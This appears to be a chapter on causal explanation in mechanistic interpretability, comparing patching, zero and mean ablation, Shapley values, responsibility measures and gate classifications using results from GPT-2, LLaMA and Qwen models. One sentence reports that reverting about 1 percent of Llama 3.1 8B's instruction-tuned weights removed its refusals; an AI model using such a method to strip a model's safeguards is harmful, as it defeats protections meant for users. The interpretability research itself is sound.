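Large language models contain natural counterparts of k. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, an early open model from Meta, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at each layer. Half of them are smaller than about 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. These large values always occur in the same two dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

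The massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 5.5 percent of that average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1 percent of the average. Activations of ordinary size had standard deviations larger than their averages.

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model. They measured perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering tests. For LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite and accuracy fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead of zero left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94 percent.

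Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. The table gives the perplexity of some of them on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B (Sun and colleagues) | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B (Owen and colleagues) | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B (Owen and colleagues) | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
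| Falcon-7B (Owen and colleagues) | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B (Owen and colleagues) | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B (Owen and colleagues) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the activations to their average made almost no difference in any of these models. Setting them to zero severely damaged some models and barely affected others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models it would damage.

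In the LLaMA models, the massive activations are close to being merely potential difference makers. All of the model's output depends on them, but they account for almost none of its variation. Sun and colleagues describe them as biases, the constant terms that engineers often build into a network's formulas. When the researchers gave a model's attention layers explicit constants of this kind during training, the model did not develop massive activations.

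This conclusion depends on how one defines the variable. It holds for "the activation at the first full stop", but not for "the activation at the fifth token", which is massive if the fifth token is the first full stop and ordinary if it is a noun in mid-sentence. Even the first definition can fail when prompts differ in format. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B's massive activation at the first full stop moves to the start of the text when the prompt begins with a special marker token. In a population that includes prompts with and without the marker, the activation at the full stop therefore varies enormously. Copying the ordinary value into a run that has the massive one would in effect remove the massive activation and probably do great damage, so the activation would be an actual difference maker.

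### Super weights

Some researchers have gone further and looked for single weights that a model cannot do without. A weight is a number that a network learns in training and then uses unchanged in every run. Yu and colleagues identified certain "super weights" as critical, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that setting them to zero badly damages two small OLMo models.

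When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, zeroing the largest weights did not change performance on any of three measures. The largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in the smaller OLMo model (1.20 compared with 0.83), so size alone does not identify a super weight. The Qwen and Gemma models may still have super weights, since the researchers chose which weights to zero by size.

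A weight has the same value in every run of a network, so however critical it is, it cannot be an actual difference maker in a population of those runs. It could be one in a population of networks. If someone trained a hundred copies of a model and the weight differed between them, that might explain why some copies work better than others. A weight can therefore explain why a network can write English, but not why it wrote "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another.

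### What swapping and zeroing measure

Many components are neither constant like k nor 0 on half of the prompts like a. For these, the effects of swapping and zeroing depend on different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works them out for a component that simply adds a number to the output:

effect of patching from prompt A into prompt B = (contribution on A) − (contribution on B)

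effect of zeroing on prompt B = −(contribution on B)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two prompts, while the effect of zeroing it depends on its contribution on one of them. Neither effect limits the size of the other. If a component contributes 5 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but zeroing it removes 5. If it contributes 5 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, zeroing it on B changes nothing, but patching it from A into B adds 5.

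The two methods can give opposite results about which components matter to a decision. The following table adapts an example from one of Khemais's proofs. Two heads each add 1 to the difference "is" minus "are" after "The manager" and subtract 0.5 from it after "The managers", and nothing else contributes.

| Run on "The managers" | Head 1 | Head 2 | "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
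| Head 1 patched from "The manager" | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Head 1 set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either head makes the network rank "is" above "are", but zeroing either head leaves "are" ranked higher. Someone who only patched would conclude that each head controls the verb, while someone who only zeroed would conclude that neither is necessary.

For Waters's purposes the contrast is the right quantity, because it is what varies. It also doesn't depend on how the network happens to divide a constant among its parts, whereas the result of zero ablation partly does, even though that division has no effect on the network's behaviour. For example, an engineer could add 0.5 to everything Head 1 contributes and subtract 0.5 from a constant elsewhere in the same layer. The network's output would be the same on every prompt, and so would the result of every patch. But Head 1 would now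 contribute 0 after "The managers", so zeroing it there would do nothing.

### The average over many prompts

The same contrast appears when researchers average over a population. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare swapping with zeroing by the average squared change in the output. Suppose that a component's contribution is m + c, where m is the same on every prompt and c varies around 0 with variance V. If the output responds linearly and the donor is a random run, the averages are:

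| Intervention | Change in the output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | c in the donor − c in this run | 2V |
| Mean ablation | −c | V |
| Zero ablation | −(m + c) | V + m² |

For a constant component, V is 0, so only zeroing has an effect. The massive activations fit this pattern. A component is an actual difference maker if V is above 0, and 2V is one measure of how much it matters.

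Guo and colleagues divide these averages by twice the variance of the output, then subtract the figure for zeroing from the figure for swapping. They call a component a channel for content if the result is positive and a "substrate" if it is negative. This distinction differs from Waters's because the sign depends on whether V exceeds m², so a component with a large constant part counts as a substrate even if it carries a good deal of information about the prompt.

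The researchers tested GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of prompts about facts, such as who owns a company. Swapping the output of the first MLP layer at the last position scored 0.181, and zeroing it scored about 0.078, a difference of +0.103. On the indirect object task, the difference for the same layer was −0.122, so zeroing did more harm than swapping. The layer's role therefore depends on the prompts, although its weights are the same in both experiments. The attention heads in layer 9 (counting from 0) had the largest positive difference on the indirect object task, at +0.446.

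The paper's scores should be read with caution, because a good part of the damage probably comes from disrupting the network rather than from giving it the wrong content. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output with random noise on the factual prompts, they got a score of 0.101, more than half the score for real activations from other factual prompts. Unrelated activations from the indirect object task scored 0.196.

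The researchers also repeated the comparison with mean ablation and took the positive difference as support for their classification. But in the linear case, swapping any component that varies always scores twice as high as mean-ablating it, so the difference could hardly have been negative.

In the linear case, a swap can score at most twice as high as zeroing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, swapping the first MLP layer scored 5.37 times as high as zeroing it. The network's response there must be far from linear, so the division into a constant part and a varying part does not describe it well.

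Guo and colleagues then tested which ranking of components is more useful. They kept only the top few of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers and zeroed the rest at the last position. The complete model answered 91.2 percent of the factual prompts correctly.

| Layers kept | Ranked by swapping | Ranked by zeroing | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
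| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

With two layers, the ranking by zeroing did no better than chance. It included the first attention layer. Removing that layer damages the model badly, but it did not stand out under swapping, as one would expect of a component with a large constant part. With four or eight layers, the two rankings were about equally accurate, so the experiment gives only limited support for ranking by swaps.

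### How far the two effects differ in practice

Khemais measured both effects on the same component of a small transformer trained for the purpose. Each prompt lists some keys with their values, followed by one of two markers and one more symbol. With the first marker, the symbol is a key and the network has to give its value. With the second, the network has to use a fixed code to decode the symbol into a different key before giving that key's value.

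Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two kinds of prompt changed the answer 85 percent of the time and moved the network's score by a median of 1.043 times the gap between the two runs. By this test, the layer accounts for the whole difference. But when Khemais edited the network's weights to remove the directions in which that layer's output differed between the two kinds of prompt, the network still answered 57 percent of the second kind correctly. Nearly all of its wrong answers came from reading the symbol without decoding it, so the edit had damaged the decoding but not the lookup.

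In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for the same gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that was not trained for the experiment. The test used five pairs of indirect object prompts, with the two people swapping roles between the prompts in each pair. For each pair, Khemais searched 364 attention heads and MLP layers and chose up to six that, when patched together, moved the score on one prompt furthest towards the score on the other. Khemais then set the same components to zero.

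| Names | Recovered by patching | Gap between patching and zeroing | Difference left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The second column gives the share of the difference between the two prompts' scores that patching closes. The third gives the size of the gap between this share and the effect of zeroing on one of the prompts, regardless of which is larger. The last column gives the share of the original difference that remains when the six components are set to zero on both prompts.

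In the pair with Anna and Mike, giving one run the six activations of the other made the two scores equal, as part (b) of Waters's definition requires. Setting the six components to zero in both runs also makes the runs alike in those components, but 76 percent of the difference between the scores remained. The rest of the network evidently responds to the difference between the prompts quite differently when the six components are at zero. The six together can therefore account for the actual difference between the runs, even though fixing them at an artificial value does not remove it.

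Khemais describes the findings as mixed, and five pairs in one model are too few to estimate how large the gap usually is. The search also worked worst on the pair with the smallest gap. But the gap was at least 0.224 for all five pairs, so a researcher cannot use one effect in place of the other.

### Choosing the prompts

The five pairs test the same behaviour in sentences that differ mainly in their names, but the search selected different components for them. One head appeared in all five sets and another in four. The other 16 components appeared in three sets or fewer, most of them in only one. A list of difference makers for "Mary" and "John" therefore does not establish which components make a difference for indirect objects in general.

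Guo and colleagues varied the population deliberately. A factual prompt has a subject and a relation, such as being a citizen of somewhere or performing some kind of music. They restricted the donors to prompts with the same relation, or to prompts with the same subject, and measured the effect of a swap in GPT-2 small:

| Donor prompt | First MLP layer | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
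| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little change from 0.067 |

Among prompts that share a subject, the attention heads in layer 9 account for very little, because their contribution depends mostly on the subject. Among prompts that share a relation, the first MLP layer accounts for much less than it does otherwise. By holding one feature of the prompts fixed at a time, the researchers learned what information each component carries, which a single score over a mixed set of prompts would have hidden.

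Often, though, someone wants to know about a single output, such as why the network wrote "Mary". One run contains no variation, so Waters's definitions do not apply, just as they did not apply to the making of a single protein molecule. The researcher has to supply a second prompt for comparison, and which components count as difference makers depends on that prompt. If it has Mary as the giver, the components that track which name occurs twice will differ between the runs. If it has two new names in the same roles, the components that copy names will differ, while those that only record positions may not. If it is an unrelated text, such as a shopping list, almost all the components will differ.

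Resample ablation on a single prompt still requires the researcher to choose a population, which consists of the original prompt and the prompts from which the donors are drawn. If two researchers run otherwise identical ablations on the same sentence, but one takes donors from the same template and the other takes them from the internet, they are studying different populations.

### Chains, whole layers and effects that cancel

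Even with a fixed set of prompts, a network rarely has one component that is *the* actual difference maker. For example, information about the subject's number might go from the subject's token to a head in layer 3, then to the MLP in layer 7, and then to the logit. If each link just passes on what it receives, they all vary together, and each fully accounts for the output in the sense of (a) and (b). But each violates (c), because a swap at any other link would change the output too.

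Waters dealt with the same problem in bacteria by taking one step at a time, from DNA to mRNA and from mRNA to protein. The equivalent in a network is to choose a layer and compare only the components that run in parallel there. One component may then be the difference maker among those compared. If one researcher credits the layer 3 head with a behaviour and another credits the layer 7 MLP, they do not disagree, because they compared components at different points along one chain.

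Choosing a layer creates another difficulty, because the best candidate at every layer is the entire residual stream. The later layers compute the output from the stream at all positions and from nothing else that depends on the prompt. Runs with the same stream therefore have the same output, and giving every run the same stream makes all the outputs equal. Any other variable that changes the output does so by changing this stream or by acting later in the computation. It follows from the architecture alone, without any experiment, that the whole stream at any layer meets the conditions for any behaviour of any transformer. Finding that a component fully accounts for an output is therefore informative only to the extent that the component is small compared with the stream around it.

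Effects can also disappear when researchers average them. Let the output be 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR):

| a | b | Output | Output after patching the other value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every patch that changes a also changes the output. But raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when b is 0 and subtracts 1 when b is 1, so the average effect is zero if the two cases are equally common. A researcher who reports only this average will conclude that a makes no difference. If b were 0 in every prompt, the same researcher would find that a completely determines the output.

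Both a and b are actual difference makers on the full set by Waters's weaker definition, which requires only one swap that changes an output. Averaging the absolute or squared changes shows that they make a difference. With random swaps, half of the donors have the other value of a, so the average squared change is 0.5. The output's variance is 0.25, and dividing 0.5 by twice the variance gives a score of 1 on the scale Guo and colleagues use. The score for b is also 1, the same score either component would get if it alone determined the output.

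## Several necessary components: how to divide the credit

In the exclusive-or example, the scores for a and b add up to twice the variation to be explained. Similarly, in the network that needs all three parts A, B and C, the effects of removing each part on its own add up to 30, which is three times the network's output of 10.

### Why the effects add up to more than the output

The three effects can add up to more than 10 without contradiction because each compares the intact network with a different damaged one. Adding them counts the same loss of 10 three times. If a researcher instead removes the parts one after another, the losses add up to 10. Removing A first causes a loss of 10, and then removing B and C causes no further loss. But this method attributes the whole loss to whichever part the researcher happens to remove first.

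Epidemiologists have the same problem with attributable fractions. The attributable fraction for a cause is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland use invented yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. In the last group, not smoking would have lowered the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of the cases. Not drinking would have lowered it from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 percent, and the two fractions add up to 142 percent.

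Dividing up the 12 cases shows where the surplus comes from:

| Source of the cases | Cases | Prevented by not smoking | Prevented by not drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking by itself | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Drinking by itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The two in combination | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 8 |

The six cases in the fourth row count towards both fractions because giving up either habit would have prevented them. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. If smoking accounts for 75 percent of cases, other causes can still account for more than 25 percent. Similarly, if removing one attention head destroys 90 percent of a behaviour, the other heads may still account for far more than 10 percent of it.

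Biologists have argued about the same issue when dividing traits between genes and environment. Richard Lewontin's *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can work out how much of the wall each man built by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement of bricks and mortar will give each man's share.

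In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, Elliott Sober (1988) distinguishes how much each cause contributed from how much difference it made. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, it makes sense to ask either question. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it only makes sense to ask how much difference each man made. Without the man who mixed the mortar, for instance, there would have been no wall.

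A transformer contains both separable contributions and contributions that depend on each other. The final vector is a sum of terms, so each head's own term directly adds a definite amount to a logit, once we fix the rescaling that comes just before the logits. But in the indirect object circuit, a name mover head adds to the score of "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads have directed its attention away from "John". The addition depends on both kinds of head acting together, so there is no definite answer to how much of it is due to each.

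### Removal, Shapley values and responsibility

Researchers often want a score for each component even when the contributions do not add up to the total effect. Three common scores give different answers because they measure different things.

A part's removal score is the output lost when that part is removed and the rest keep running. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it, one starts with no parts working and adds them one at a time, crediting each part with the rise in output when it is added. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. The values add up to the total output because the rises in each order add up to that total.

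Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility in 2004. It applies to a yes-or-no outcome, and Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the definition:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + the smallest number of other changes that make this part decisive)

The other changes must leave the outcome as it was. If no such changes could make a part decisive, its responsibility is 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

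The table compares the scores for four networks that all output 10. In the first three columns of numbers, the scores are in the order A, B, C:

| How the output depends on the parts | Removal | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs all three | 10, 10, 10 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Any one is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| They add 2, 3 and 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1 |
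| It needs A, and either B or C | 10, 0, 0 | 6.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

In the first network, the output stays at 0 until the last part joins, and then rises to 10. Three parts can join in six orders, and each part comes last in two of them, so its Shapley value is 10 × 2/6 ≈ 3.33. Removing any one part is enough to change the outcome, so each has a responsibility of 1.

In the second network, the first part to join brings the output to 10 and the others add nothing. Each part comes first in two of the six orders, so each Shapley value is again 3.33. Removing one part doesn't change the output while another still works. A part becomes decisive only after the other two are removed, so its responsibility is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

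In the third network, each part adds the same amount whichever other parts are present, so removal and Shapley values give it the same credit. The responsibilities are for the outcome "the output is exactly 10", which removing any part would change. For the outcome "the output is at least 6", C is the only part whose removal alone changes the outcome, because it leaves 5. Removing A or B changes the outcome only if the other is already gone, so the responsibilities of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Responsibility does not measure the size of a contribution, and it can change with the threshold that defines the outcome.

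In the fourth network, A completes the output whenever it does not join first, which is in four of the six orders. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley values are therefore 10 × 4/6 for A and 10 × 1/6 each for B and C.

The removal score predicts what happens if someone disables one part of the working network. It is an effect in Woodward's sense, with the other parts as the background. Responsibility measures how far the actual situation is from one in which the part would be decisive. It resembles Woodward's test for single events, which also allows other variables to take values they did not actually have. Two gunmen who shoot at once each have a responsibility of 1/2.

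The Shapley value divides a total among parts by giving equal weight to every order in which they could join. This is a reasonable way to share costs or winnings, but a poor guide to what happens in experiments. It gives the same scores to the first two networks, although removing one part destroys the first network's output and leaves the second's unchanged. Removing or adding a single part never changes either network's output by 3.33, because that score is an average over different combinations of other parts being present. Most of those combinations may never occur when the network runs normally.

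Shapley values and responsibility also take a lot of computation, because they depend on how the network behaves with many combinations of parts missing. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, since the components' effects need not simply add. That is 8 runs for three components and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Bertossi notes that calculating responsibility exactly is intractable even when every input is a yes-or-no feature.

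Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of components instead of assigning each a share of the credit. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the top k components, and mixes activations from another prompt into the rest. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. The method came first on a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They also applied it to the weights that changed when Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. Returning 1 percent of the model's weights to their earlier values stopped it from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained.

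This is a useful result about a set of weights, but it does not show what each weight contributed. An order can also rank parts differently when their roles are identical. In the fourth network, the best order puts A and B first and C last, or A and C first and B last. Whichever part comes last looks unimportant, even though B and C do exactly the same thing.

### Shares of the variance

Another approach is to take the variation in the output across a set of prompts and divide it among the components. Geneticists do something similar when they estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin argued that such shares describe a particular population and do not show how much genes or environment contribute to the trait in general.

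Suppose the output is 10ab, where a and b are independent and each is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The output is 10 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 10² × 1/4 × 3/4 = 18.75. The part due to a alone is the variance of the average output for each value of a. That average is 5 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so the variance is 2.5² = 6.25. The same calculation for b also gives 6.25. The remaining 6.25 is the interaction, the variation that neither component accounts for by itself.

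The shares change if b is more often 1, although the network stays the same:

| | b is 1 on 50% of prompts | b is 1 on 90% of prompts | b is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 18.75 | 24.75 | 25 |
| Due to a alone | 6.25 (33%) | 20.25 (82%) | 25 (100%) |
| Due to b alone | 6.25 (33%) | 2.25 (9%) | 0 |
| Interaction | 6.25 (33%) | 2.25 (9%) | 0 |

In the second column of numbers, the average output is 9 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so the variance of these averages is 4.5² = 20.25. The average output is 5 when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0, but b is 0 on only a tenth of the prompts, so the variance of these averages is 5² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.25.

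On any prompt where a and b are both 1, setting either one to zero still causes the full drop of 10. The rising share for a therefore means that a explains more of the differences among these prompts, not that the network depends on it more than before. In the last column, a is the only actual difference maker in Waters's sense. Choosing prompts on which only one component varies does distinguish between two necessary components, but it answers which one explains the differences among those prompts, not how much the network depends on each.

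These shares add up to 100 percent only because the interaction has its own row. The swapping score that Guo and colleagues use includes the interaction in the score of every component involved. When a and b are each 1 on half of the prompts, they each score 67 percent, for a total of 133 percent. In the exclusive-or example, the interaction accounts for all of the variance, so both components get the full score.

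### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers can describe how the components combine instead of dividing the credit. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate, according to how several components act on a later one. In an AND gate, the later component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount.

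They argue that noising finds every input to AND and ADDER gates but not to OR gates, whereas denoising finds every input to OR and ADDER gates but not to AND gates. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that noising a single input switches off an AND gate but not an OR gate, and that denoising a single input switches on an OR gate but not an AND gate. Both interventions change an ADDER gate's output.

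Chen and colleagues describe what happens when a program searches for the circuit automatically. One kind of search tests the two inputs to an OR gate in turn and leaves out any that seem unnecessary. Noising the first changes nothing, so the program leaves it out. Noising the second now switches the gate off, so the program keeps it. If the program had tested the second input before the first, it would have kept the first instead. A search that estimates all the effects at once from the intact network finds neither input.

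They confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads. For the AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1 unless a researcher removes it, and x is the sum of their outputs:

AND: output = max(0, x − 1)

OR: output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

With both heads working, x is 2 and the AND and OR gates both output 1. With one head missing, x is 1, so the AND gate outputs 0 but the OR gate still outputs 1. The ADDER gate outputs the sum of the heads' contributions, which are 1 and 1.5. The three search programs that Chen and colleagues tried all behaved as predicted.

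They classify connections in a real model by running a search once with noising and once with denoising. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The results mostly made sense for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Inputs to the same AND gate tended to come from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed signals from both the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads. Inputs to the same OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

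The method also shows that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing all of the behaviour's causes. The smallest circuit that preserves the output includes every AND and ADDER input, but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every OR and ADDER input, but only one input to each AND gate. Repeated searches found more similar circuits when they used both noising and denoising. On the indirect object task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, one program's repeated searches differed by about 90 more connections on average when it used noising alone than when it used both. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found with both were no better at reproducing the model's output.

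The proportions of gates found reflect the search program more than they reflect GPT-2. One program, ACDC, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Two others, EAP and EdgePruning, found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how the programs divide credit. If an AND gate with two inputs contributes 0.8 to the output, the programs assign 0.4 to each input. A program that selects for large individual effects therefore tends to drop both, even though removing either one would reduce the output by the full 0.8.

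The classification also depends on thresholds. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising results and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches keep the same number of connections, which is a convenient rule rather than a fact about the model. They also say the three gates can form any circuit, but this is true only if components can subtract as well as add. Switching on an input never lowers the output of the gates as described here, but it sometimes lowers the output of an exclusive or. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small also lower a score.

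### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, describe a component by three numbers instead of one. They measure how much adding the component improves the result, for every possible combination of the other components under study. They then define:

- unique part = the smallest gain with any combination
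- redundant part = the gain when the component is added alone − the smallest gain
- synergistic part = the largest gain − the gain when the component is added alone

The three parts add up to the largest gain. In the networks that output 10, with the gain measured as the rise in output, the definitions give:

| How the output depends on the parts | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
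| It needs all three | 0 | 0 | 10 for each |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 10 for each | 0 |
| They add 2, 3 and 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| It needs A, and either B or C | 0 | 0 | 10 for each |

Unlike the Shapley value, these numbers differ between the first and second networks. But they fail in the last network, where B and C both have a redundant part of 0 even though they are interchangeable. This happens because the definition counts redundancy only in what a component achieves alone, and B achieves nothing without A.

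A separate score for pairs does detect it. For each combination of the other components, Aghilar and colleagues compare the gain from adding both members of a pair with the sum of the gains from adding each alone. If the joint gain is ever larger, the pair has some synergy, and if it is ever smaller, the pair has some redundancy. When A is already working, adding B or C alone raises the output by 10, and adding both also raises it by 10. The joint gain is 10 less than the sum, so B and C have a redundancy of 10.

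They also prove that standard scores for pairs can miss or misrepresent an effect that involves three components. Suppose that the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one or two inputs is no help at all, and knowing the third as well gives the answer. Some standard scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4. The new method gives each input a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2. (The average squared error falls from 1/2 to 0 when the last input becomes available.)

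The researchers then tested ten heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran all 1,024 combinations of working and mean-ablated heads, and measured the gains in logit difference. Some of the results follow, with head 9.6 meaning head 6 in layer 9:

| Head | Role | Gain when added alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
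| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

Heads 9.9 and 10.0 do not help when added alone but improve the output in some combinations. This fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which name movers depend on other heads. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that testing one component at a time misses heads that help only in combination. Their evidence supports this for tests that add one head while the other nine are missing, as in denoising, but not for ordinary ablation, which removes one head while the others work.

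Head 9.6 is harder to interpret. Its redundant part is 1.368, but the most it ever adds to the logit difference is 0.192, the sum of its three parts. Most of the redundant part comes from a combination in which adding the head lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with backup behaviour. But if other components were simply substituting for the head, adding it would at worst have no effect. Something else must be lowering the logit difference, such as another component changing its output when the head is restored.

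The scores for pairs give a mixed picture of heads with the same role:

| Pair of roles | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last row is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that these two kinds of head supply the same sort of signal by different routes. The first two rows do not support a simple rule that heads with the same role are interchangeable. They show more synergy than redundancy, although the paper's caption describes such pairs as mainly redundant. Each score is the largest value across 256 combinations of the other eight heads, so a high score may reflect a combination that never occurs in normal use.

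### Reading pairwise ablations

Many researchers test for interactions by removing two components separately and then together. It is easy to read the result backwards. The table shows the changes in an output of 10 for a network with only two parts:

| How the output depends on the parts | Removing A, B, both | Joint effect of removal | Adding A, B, both | Joint effect of adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
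| It needs both | 10, 10, 10 | Smaller than the sum | 0, 0, 10 | Larger than the sum |
| Either one is enough | 0, 0, 10 | Larger than the sum | 10, 10, 10 | Smaller than the sum |
| They add 4 and 6 | 4, 6, 10 | Equal to the sum | 4, 6, 10 | Equal to the sum |

Redundant parts do the same job, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects when a researcher adds them to a network that lacks them, as Aghilar and colleagues do. Many people expect this pattern in general, but it reverses when a researcher removes parts from a working network. Redundant parts then have a joint effect larger than the sum, and jointly necessary parts have a smaller one.

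*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) correctly treats a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects as evidence that some components can replace others. Removing eleven name mover and backup name mover heads from GPT-2 small separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice as much. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

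Several other recent papers apply the label "redundant" to the opposite result. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied language models trained on medical questions. In one, AlphaMed-8B, removing a set of attention heads lowered the score of the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one by 5.557, and removing a set of MLP neurons lowered it by 2.071. Removing both sets lowered it by 5.822, less than the sum of the separate effects, 7.628. They call this redundancy because the two sets overlap. Much of what the model loses without the neurons is indeed already lost without the heads, but this could happen because the heads pass information to the neurons, in which case neither set could replace the other. The researchers caution that this was a single measurement.

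*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same inference about a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Zeroing two first-layer heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.244, while zeroing both together lowered it by only 0.732. The paper calls them the most strongly redundant pair and adds that they are highly similar. Their similarity is some evidence that they do the same job, but the ablation result is evidence against it.

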